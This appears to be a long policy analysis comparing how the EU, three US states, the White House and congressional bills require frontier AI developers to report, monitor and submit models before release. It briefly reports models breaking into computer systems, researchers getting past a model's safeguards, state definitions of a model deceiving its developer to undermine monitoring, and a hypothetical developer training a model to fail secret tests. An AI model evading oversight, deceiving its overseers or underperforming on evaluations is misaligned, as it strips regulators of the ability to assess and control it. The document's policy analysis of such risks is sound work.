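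A legislature could turn the European arrangement into an approval regime with few changes. The arrangement already includes a list of contents for a model report, requires the developer to notify the Commission early, and lets officials ask for what is missing. The law would need to make the report due some weeks before release, forbid the release until the AI Office confirmed that the report was complete, and give the Office a short deadline for doing so.

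### Companies that did not sign the Code

Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Companies that don't sign do not have to send the AI Office a model report, but they have the same duties under the Act as signatories and must show the Commission that they meet them by other adequate means.

Companies that sign the Code give officials a report without being asked. The Commission's guidelines for developers encourage a company that hasn't signed to compare its own measures with those in the Code and explain the gaps. They also warn that such a company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the Commission will know less about how it manages risk.

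Even signatories don't get full legal protection. The Omnibus states in its preamble that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a company complies with the law. It also dropped the procedure for the Commission to approve the Code through binding legislation. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the Code is adequate, and developers can rely on the Code if that assessment is favourable.

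An incomplete model report is hard to penalize by itself, because the Commission fines companies for violating the Act, and the Act does not mention model reports. If Larkspur signed the Code and then sent a report without its risk assessment, officials would have to argue that Larkspur had lost its easiest way to prove compliance and had no other. They would probably succeed if Larkspur could not produce a risk assessment. If Larkspur had done the assessment but left it out of the report, the case would be much harder, although Larkspur would have to hand the assessment over when the Office requested it.

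The advantage of the voluntary approach is that the Code could go into far more detail than the Act, because developers contributed to it and experts can revise it without new legislation. But the parts most useful for a completeness review, including the list of contents and the release-day deadline, bind only the companies that agreed to them.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office had trouble getting information before its powers took effect. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an official complained that larger developers were hesitant to share it, even when the Act already required them to publish a summary of their training data. Some smaller companies had been more forthcoming. The size of the fines may explain why the Commission used its new powers soon after August.

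By 26 August the European Commission had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, described this as the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act. The requests followed several incidents in which AI models had broken into other organizations' computers. A Commission spokesman said the questions mostly concerned safety and copyright, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The requests are a preliminary step that may lead to a formal investigation.

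Accounts of the requests differ somewhat. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by the news site Euractiv, says that more than 30 companies received requests about copyright, while a smaller number of developers of the most advanced models received separate requests about their security. If this is right, the figure of 30 overstates how many companies had to answer questions about dangerous capabilities.

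The security questions cover several subjects from the Code. The Commission asks how developers protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, what access they give outside evaluators, what they did about the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. Officials can use the last question to obtain much of what a monitoring plan would contain. They can ask it of a developer that never signed the Code, and ask again if the answer is too vague.

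Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that some developers did not receive the security questions because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. That is sensible if those companies had answered the same questions informally. But officials made different requests of different companies, and outsiders can't tell whether the informal answers were as complete. By 9 September, the Commission had not named the recipients or published any findings.

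Requiring every developer to file its monitoring plan would be fairer than questioning a selected few, and would take officials less work than drafting each request, but someone would still have to read the plans. The AI Office had about 140 staff in spring 2026, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work*. The Omnibus has since given the Office more systems to supervise and requires the EU to provide "adequate resources", but the money depends on the ordinary budget. Forty people can check whether a few dozen plans are complete, but will find it much harder to judge whether the plans would work.

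## California, New York and Illinois: publication instead of approval

The laws of California, New York and Illinois require the developer of a frontier model to publish a report on its own website, but no official has to accept the report or even read it. Officials may notice a missing section only months after the release, if at all. Under the EU's Code, by contrast, the AI Office at least receives a report when a signatory releases a frontier model.

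California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Governor Gavin Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed one version in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and its requirements take effect in stages from 2027.

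All three laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models in these states as everywhere else.

### What developers publish, and what they file

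The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires two public documents. The first is a safety framework, which a large developer must write, publish and follow. It must address ten topics, including how the developer decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased weights. The bill defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, including a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

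The second document is a transparency report, which the developer must publish for each new or substantially modified model no later than the model's release. Every frontier developer must give seven basic facts, including the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework.

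New York and Illinois copied most of this, but added some duties of their own:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Release report | On the developer's website, before or at release | Same | Same |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | To the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services, normally every three months | To the state's emergency management agency, normally every three months |
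| Disclosure statement about the company | None | Filed with the office; renewed every two years | Filed with the agency; renewed every year |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

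Lawyers disagree about when Illinois's release reports become mandatory. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives the date as 2028, but the statute sets that date only for the framework and the audits. The disagreement hardly matters in practice, because California already requires nearly the same report.

None of the three laws requires an official to check the contents of a release report. California's Office of Emergency Services, for example, has to review incident reports but not frameworks or release reports. The check would be easy, since anyone could open the page on release day and see whether it had a section on outside evaluators. Illinois requires the summaries in machine-readable form, so a simple program might be able to detect a missing one within minutes.

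An omission can still be a violation. In all three states the attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a report without its risk assessments presumably isn't one. However, the maximum fine in California is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clauses don't mention smaller developers, so a smaller company that published no release report would be breaking the law but would not face this fine.

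Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. A reader who sees that a passage is missing can't tell whether it contained the required information.

### Describing an approach to monitoring

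None of the ten framework topics is monitoring a model after release. The closest is "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents", which a developer can hardly do without some monitoring. The framework must also define thresholds for a model's capabilities, but Larkspur's limit of 200 flagged accounts concerns how people use the model, so Larkspur could leave it out of the framework.

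California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. If Larkspur writes that it identifies incidents through appropriate internal processes and responds promptly, it has described an approach, though the reader learns almost nothing. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. The two lists of topics match, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says that the states require identical frameworks, but New York's wording gives an official a better argument against Larkspur's sentence. Neither law requires the developer to specify a signal, a level or a person with authority to act.

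A large developer must follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. If Larkspur's framework promises to suspend flagged accounts within a day and Larkspur takes a week, it has broken the law. But if the framework promises only to act "where appropriate", the attorney general has little basis for a suit. The laws therefore give developers a reason to be vague. The ban on misleading statements doesn't help much, because vague statements are rarely false.

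Developers can also change their frameworks. They have 30 days after a material change to publish the new version with a justification, so the old version might remain on a developer's website for weeks after the company has stopped following it.

### Internal use

The three laws are stricter about internal use than about monitoring after release. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. It must also describe how it reviews its risk assessments before using a model extensively inside the company.

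The bill version of California's SB 53 would have required companies to publish their risk assessments for internal models, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) said no major developer was then doing. The enacted law instead requires large developers to send confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. In New York, the state office must agree to any schedule other than three months.

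This duty has the same weakness as FDA's rule on surveillance plans for drugs. It applies to "any assessment" of risk from internal use, so a company that assessed nothing might have nothing to send. The framework duty partly fixes this, since the company must describe how it assesses these risks and then do what it described. But the company doesn't have to send the summaries before internal use begins, and California's law gives officials no power to stop that use if a summary is late or lacks detail.

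### Incident reports and their deadlines

All three laws use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as loss of control over a model or theft of its weights, if either results in death or injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring, even if no one is injured, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and clearly increases catastrophic risk.

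If someone stole a copy of Larkspur's weights but had not yet used it to hurt anyone, Larkspur would not have to report the theft as a critical safety incident. Under the EU's Code, the theft alone would be reportable.

California gives a developer 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also allows 72 hours and uses a reasonable-belief standard, but it requires the developer to report to the attorney general as well as the agency. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

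All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*, a guide for in-house lawyers, notes that SB 53 doesn't define "discover" and advises companies to define it themselves. A company that checks its logs monthly will discover an incident later than one that checks hourly, so its 15 days will start later. As in the EU, a reporting deadline achieves little without regular monitoring.

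### New York's disclosure statement

New York has a rule that looks more like licensing because, taken literally, it makes filing a condition of release. From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the new office's costs.

The statement contains very little about safety, however. It must give:

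- the company's name and any other names under which it does business
- its main address and its offices in New York
- its principal owners
- three people whom officials can contact

The statement describes the company, not any particular model. Larkspur could file one and release four models over the next two years without filing again, as long as its details didn't change.

The Act doesn't say that the office must accept a statement before it takes effect, or that the office may reject one. But the statement must be in the form the office prescribes and contain "all the information required by the office". If Larkspur left out its owners, an official could reasonably argue that Larkspur had no valid statement on file and was operating illegally.

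Larkspur might not find this very alarming. After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day without a statement, or $365,000 for a full year. The attorney general might also seek the larger penalty for failing to send a compliant document. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have let the attorney general block a model, according to *Simple summary of AI safety laws*, but the amended Act provides no power to block a model or order its withdrawal.

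The wording is broad enough that the office could arguably add a monitoring plan to the required information, and Larkspur would then need to file one before it could lawfully operate. A court might well disagree, since everything else in the statement identifies the company, and legislators had dropped the power to block models. Using the office's power to make rules would be safer. The Act lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as having developers send it their frameworks. A rule requiring developers to send in their monitoring plans would fit this power fairly well, but a company that ignored the rule would probably face only a fine.

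Illinois copied the disclosure statement, with the same contents and daily fine. Its Act has no matching provision on additional reporting requirements, so a monitoring plan would be harder to add there.

### Illinois's annual audits

From 2028, large developers in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have met the duties on frameworks and release reports. Illinois is the first state to require this, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to CSIS, California's legislators added a requirement for outside checks to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote, and New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

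Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor has access to unredacted documents and reports any material deviation from the law. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework. This assessment comes close to identifying who has the power to act on a warning, but none of the three laws requires a framework to name that person.

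An auditor could easily find that a risk assessment is missing, but perhaps not until long after the model's release. Suppose Larkspur releases a model on 1 February 2028 and leaves the test results out of its report. If its auditor finishes on 31 January 2029, Larkspur then has 30 days to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit report. The public may therefore not learn of the omission until early March 2029, 13 months after the release, when Larkspur will probably be selling a newer model.

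The audit may still improve the next report, and a company that expects an audit has a reason to be more careful the first time. But the auditor checks compliance and doesn't have to test the model. Illinois officials receive the audit report with the developer's redactions, so they may see less than the auditor did.

California moved in the same direction in September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws that create standards for independent AI audits and a state registry of auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of the laws' authors, as saying that the industry could not be left to "grade its own homework". The laws should make qualified auditors easier to find, which would matter if California later made audits of frontier developers compulsory.

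### SB 53's first year

It is still hard to judge how well developers have complied with SB 53. In February 2026, state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said it was too soon to assess because it had been in force for only about a month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). According to Mondaq's guide, the Office of Emergency Services had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving companies contact details to use in the meantime.

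*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, lists how detailed a safety framework should be among the choices California still faced in November. An attorney general can sue over a framework that skips a topic, but would struggle to prove that two vague sentences on it are too little when the state hasn't said how much detail it requires. The report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

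From January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized information about incidents each year, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from employees. Neither has to say how many frameworks or release reports were incomplete, so official reports won't settle whether developers comply. California also has no equivalent of FDA's refusal letters to study, because nobody is required to check the documents for completeness.

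Outsiders can find some omissions by comparing the published documents with the statute, but an employee is more likely to reveal that a company ran a test and left it out of the report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents when they report violations to the attorney general. Illinois's law has similar protections, but New York's amended Act does not.

### The case for publication

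Publication takes a developer almost no time. Larkspur can finish its report in the morning and release the model in the afternoon, whereas a completeness check like FDA's for drugs could delay the release by two months.

Publication also lets many more people look for problems, since a rival company or a university researcher can read a framework and criticize it. Before SB 53, developers decided for themselves whether to publish a report on a model and what to put in it, and California's legislators found that these reports were not consistent or sufficient. A compulsory list of contents at least gives critics a standard to measure a report against.

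No official can veto a model's release. A California official can't delay it by calling the company's file incomplete, as FDA briefly did with Moderna's vaccine, because the company doesn't need the official's acceptance.

Singer and colleagues add that AI changes so quickly that strict rules may entrench the wrong policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. They argue that making companies disclose what they know gives legislators better information for the next law. This is a good reason to begin with publication, provided the disclosures are complete enough to learn from.

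### The missing check before release

*Trust but Verify* is named after an approach in which companies design their own safety practices and government bodies verify their claims. The state laws let companies release models before any government body has verified those claims. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the report that California's governor commissioned before the law passed: "Transparency alone is insufficient". This objection is strongest for models with published weights, because a later lawsuit or audit can't recall the weights.

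GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three state laws together move American regulation towards something comparable to the EU AI Act. The comparison is fair for the contents of the documents, but the state laws do not include a power like the European Commission's to have a model withdrawn. They rely mainly on fines that a large developer could pay without much difficulty.

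States could fix part of this without requiring approval. A developer could send its release report to a state office when publishing it, and the office could post a list of missing items within a few days. The release would go ahead on time and no official could veto it, but people could see what was missing while they were still deciding whether to use the model. New York's power to add reporting requirements might be enough to start such a system.

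## The White House's pre-release review of frontier models in 2026

In 2026, the federal government asked developers for their models rather than the documents that states request. Under an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, a developer may let federal agencies test a powerful model before any outside users get it. The order describes this testing as voluntary and rules out licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use two models it had just released.

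### What the order asks for

*Executive Order 14409* (2026) is mostly about cybersecurity. It gave a group of agencies 60 days to build a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack, and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models reach that level. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

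- ask the government whether a model still in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, whose early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners. It doesn't limit how long the model may then stay with those partners, so the public could wait well over 30 days. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* correctly describes the order as a way for companies to share models before the public gets them. An earlier draft had asked for a longer period, up to 90 days before public release, and companies objected that this would slow them down, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

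The order says that nothing in this section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) reads the clause as support for a voluntary approach, although the title of its analysis refers to "mandatory implications". The clause limits only what agencies can do under that section, so it doesn't affect any power they have under other laws. The order also gives developers no rights they can enforce in court, so a developer whose review took 40 days couldn't sue under the order to end it.

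The order asks developers only for access to the model, with protections for security and trade secrets. It doesn't mention test results, a safety framework or a monitoring plan. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that companies may face probing questions about their models' design, training data and safety tests. The order also doesn't specify what happens when the review ends, so officials have no approval to give or withhold.

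Axios' *AI+ Government* points out that the order never mentions CAISI, which has tested models since the Biden administration and has more experience of this work than any other agency. CAISI had recently announced new testing agreements, but was told to take the announcement down while the White House worked on the order.

### The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. This is compatible with an official's claim, reported in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*,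 that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and failed.

The Commerce Department's directive reached Anthropic at 5:21pm on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that one company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. According to Bloomberg's report in News Times (2026), Anthropic had to "submit an application" for a licence before giving any foreign national access to the two models, and could face criminal and civil penalties for not complying. The restriction also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

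This was an approval requirement like those for medicines or reactors, except that it came three days after release and applied to two products from one company. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown calls the move unprecedented. Nobody outside the government seemed to know what would make an application succeed. On 18 June, four House members from both parties wrote to ask Commerce what criteria it would use to issue a licence, how long that would take, and who would decide whether to restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had first given Anthropic its evidence and a chance to fix the problem.

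The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that less capable models, including some from other companies, could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an interest in the result. But the House members also asked Commerce whether other models could do the same, and if Anthropic is right, it is hard to see why the directive named only Anthropic's models.

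The legal basis was also doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreign nationals from anywhere. The export rules also require the "release" of a technology, and someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce's best reply is probably that a rival could ask a model enough questions to train a copy on the answers. But under its own past rules, potential access to a technology isn't a release. At least one company had sued by 23 June.

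Commerce lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, it allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to named organizations. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Commerce said that the safeguards were now appropriate and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but it did not explain what those were. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the directive.

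Two things had visibly changed by then. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, although the filter also stops more harmless coding requests. The company had also published a set of commitments to the government:

- early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before broad release
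- prompt notice of significant misuse patterns and of new ways around the safeguards
- reports on threats before publication
- staff and computing power for joint testing and research

The second promise is a kind of monitoring duty. It specifies who must be told, but doesn't define "significant" or set a deadline for telling them. Other developers also don't know whether they have to make the same promises. If Larkspur made all four to avoid a similar directive, it still wouldn't know which of them, if any, had persuaded Commerce.

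### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance, was limiting the launch at the government's request, and had told officials who the partners were. Chief executive Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad release, as the Center for American Progress recounts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

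No public document shows that OpenAI was legally required to wait. It agreed to a request, two weeks after its main competitor had lost two models because of an export control letter. From the outside, this looked much like an approval process, with a submission, a 12-day wait and a decision. But OpenAI had no list it could use to show that it had sent everything officials needed, and officials never had to say publicly what they were still waiting for.

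### The withheld framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August and presented it to companies on 4 August, but then declined to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) notes that the order classifies the testing process but not the framework. An official told Axios that the government wouldn't "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

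Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people who attended the briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the 30-day review, the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limit its employees' access. According to Fortune (2026), a company might therefore have to restrict its own use of the model while the government tests it. This would be a significant rule about internal use, and it is odd for a voluntary framework to contain one that the public can't read.

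The framework excludes open models, whose weights are published, but a day after the briefing, The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering adding them.

None of these reports mentions a required monitoring plan. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), from September, says the framework has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that advanced models cause before their release. California's law and the EU's Code at least partly fill this gap. According to the same Axios report, companies had seen a draft of the framework and sent back changes, but they couldn't scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting, so they have been working largely from memory.

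Companies outside the meeting had even less information. Semafor pointed out beforehand that they might have to decide whether to join the framework without seeing it. By September a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for its publication. Stan argues in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the document.

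### The September accord and the new task force

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. It is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reports that it isn't legally enforceable. On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

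An outside auditor could help with monitoring by checking that a company is following its own plan. But a company that signed the accord and had no monitoring plan would face no legal penalty under it, and officials couldn't use the accord to hold back its model.

### Is this licensing?

The administration argues that these models can find serious flaws in the software that banks, hospitals and government agencies depend on, so defenders need time to prepare before everyone has access. It presents the review as a partnership with willing companies. An official told Axios that Fable 5 should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own systems, which might take a few weeks. Victoria Espinel, head of the Business Software Alliance, welcomed the order's "voluntary and phased approach", according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

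Critics with different politics think the review is effectively a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a think tank on the left, objects that the president now decides what standards models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them, without a clear law authorizing any of this. The libertarian Cato Institute dislikes FDA-style approval for AI but thinks the White House's review may be worse, because a formal regime would at least publish its reasons, allow appeals and answer to Congress. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a process that is set out in law, transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

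The critics are right about Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic needed a licence and faced penalties for acting without one. The government's power to impose those terms came from export law, not the order, so the administration can truthfully say the review itself is voluntary. But a developer deciding whether to cooperate will hardly care which law the government cites in its next letter.

There is less evidence for the wider claim that every frontier model now needs permission. The claim rests mainly on two cases within a month, and OpenAI may have agreed in the second for its own reasons, such as keeping good relations with a large customer. The Center for American Progress also concedes that another administration might have acted against Mythos in much the same way. Its stronger point is that, without published criteria, nobody can tell a security decision from a political one.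 Suspicion of a political motive was inevitable because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military contracts.

### Why nobody can prove completeness against a secret list

Suppose Larkspur submits its new hacking-capable model for review on 1 March, with its test results and the Monday monitoring plan. On 25 March an official says the submission is incomplete because it doesn't explain how Larkspur will watch for misuse by its own staff. The framework may require that explanation, in which case Larkspur made a mistake and should fix it, or the official may have invented the requirement, perhaps for good reason. Neither Larkspur nor a court nor a member of Congress can tell which is true.

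Moderna and reporters could at least compare FDA's refusal letter with a public rule. If Larkspur protested, it could rely only on what its staff remembered from a meeting, while the official would have a copy of the document.

The missing list also makes the 30-day limit hard to enforce. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), De Mooy notes that no one has defined when the clock starts, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it runs out. Officials could delay the start by calling a submission incomplete. She recommends release by default when time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific legal power. That would put reviewers under the same pressure Frances Kelsey faced, and without a public list, they could easily declare a submission incomplete just before the deadline.

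### Secret tests and a public list of documents

Supporters of secrecy cite national security and the fact that the framework is still evolving. The security argument is strong for the tests. If the exact hacking tasks were public, Larkspur could train its model to fail them, and a hostile government could learn which attacks worry American officials most. Publishing the score that makes a model "covered" could also reveal to that government how much capability the NSA considers dangerous.

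A list of required documents reveals much less. It could require every submission to include test results, a description of the safeguards and a monitoring plan, and name the elements that the plan needs. An attacker would learn nothing useful from that. Larkspur's level of 200 flagged accounts is more sensitive, because an attacker could try to stay below it, but Larkspur would put that number in a confidential filing, not the public list. If a required item revealed a particular threat, officials could move it to a classified annex for the companies concerned.

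Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who dislikes heavy regulation, makes nearly the same distinction. He told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none to hide how the programme works. De Mooy points out that export rules have done this for decades, with public thresholds for things like encryption strength and secret government assessment methods.

When capability levels are secret, a developer may not know whether it has to submit a model. The order partly solves this by letting companies ask while a model is in training. A law could also set a rough public threshold, such as the amount of computation used in training, and require every developer above it to ask. De Mooy warns that companies can design models to stay below such a threshold and that later training can add dangerous skills cheaply, so the government would still need the power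 to require review of models below it.

The argument that the framework is still evolving is weaker. The FDA, the NRC and the FAA all revise their guidance and publish the new versions. The White House could date each version of its list and hold a developer to the one in force when it submitted its model. This would also protect AI companies from the kind of late change in demands that e-cigarette makers complained about. The large developers have already seen the terms, so publication would mainly help smaller companies that weren't at the August meeting and are more likely to leave something out of their submissions.

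## Bills in Congress: what developers would file and what courts might allow

Congress could replace the White House's secret framework with a statute that lists what a developer must submit, gives officials a deadline and specifies when they may stop a release. Members of both parties have introduced bills that would do some of this, but none had become law by December 2026. None of the four bills compared here expressly requires a developer to file a monitoring plan before release.

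An early licensing proposal did include monitoring. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues from universities, think tanks and AI companies, proposed safety standards for frontier models, a duty to register and report to the government, and a way to make developers comply, possibly through licences. The suggested standards covered risk assessment and outside scrutiny before release, and monitoring the model and responding to what the developer learned afterwards.

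### Romney's 2024 bill

In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced a bill with a similar aim, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The office would design a standard test for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. A developer would run the test itself, then send the office the results and written notice that it wanted to release the model. The office could review the model and prohibit its release if the developer hadn't reduced those risks enough. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could go to prison for up to 10 years.

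The bill gives the office 90 days for the review, counted from the office's "acceptance" of the notice. It doesn't define acceptance or limit how long acceptance may take. For a second review after a prohibition, however, the 90 days run from "receipt" of the developer's request. Courts usually assume that lawmakers who use different words mean different things, so the office could probably have refused to accept a notice that arrived without test findings. If Larkspur sent such a notice on 1 March and supplied the findings on 1 April, the review could last until the end of June instead of the end of May.

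The bill doesn't expressly require a developer to wait for the result. It forbids the release of a model that the office has already prohibited, and it requires anyone "seeking to deploy" a model to test it and notify the office. Larkspur could file a complete notice, release the model an hour later and argue that it had broken no rule. The bill's repeated references to review before release would count against that argument, and the Commerce Secretary could have set a waiting period by regulation. But under the bill's text alone, the office's refusal to accept the notice would not clearly have blocked the release. The bill also doesn't specify what happens if the office misses its deadline.

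Romney's bill doesn't mention a monitoring plan, but it would have let the office demand any additional material it considered necessary for a review. If Larkspur had claimed its model was safe because staff would catch misuse and suspend accounts, officials could reasonably have asked to see the plan for doing so. The bill would have authorized $50 million for the office, more than three times CAISI's current budget. The bill's entry in AGORA (2024), a database of AI laws and proposals, lists it as defunct.

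### Hawley's bill and the open-ended request

Republican senator Josh Hawley took a different approach in September 2025 with the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Every developer of an advanced AI system would have to take part and, on request, hand over materials "necessary to carry out the program", which could include the system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could release an advanced system without complying, and violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum.

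The bill could therefore stop a release because of a missing document, but not because of a bad test result. If the department asks Larkspur for its training data and monitoring plan, and Larkspur sends only the data, Larkspur can't release the model, even if the tests find nothing wrong. If Larkspur sends everything and the tests show that the model can disable a water system, the department writes a report on the risk, but the bill gives it no power to prohibit the release.

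The request for a monitoring plan would probably be lawful, since the programme's tasks include recommending containment measures, contingency planning and ways to reduce risk. But Larkspur couldn't have known in advance that the department would want one. The bill has no fixed list of required materials, no deadline for the department, and no step where an official confirms that a submission is complete. The department could also argue that Larkspur hasn't taken part until the tests are over, and the bill doesn't limit how long they may last. Larkspur's lawyers would have to judge when the company could legally release the model, and it would face a fine of at least $1 million a day if they were wrong.

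The programme in Hawley's bill would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including any licensing requirements.

### The FRONTIER Act's disclosure statement

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House in July, is the most detailed of the four bills. It is more like the laws of California, New York and Illinois than a licensing regime. Its heaviest duties depend on a company's size over the previous three years. A "large" developer had revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

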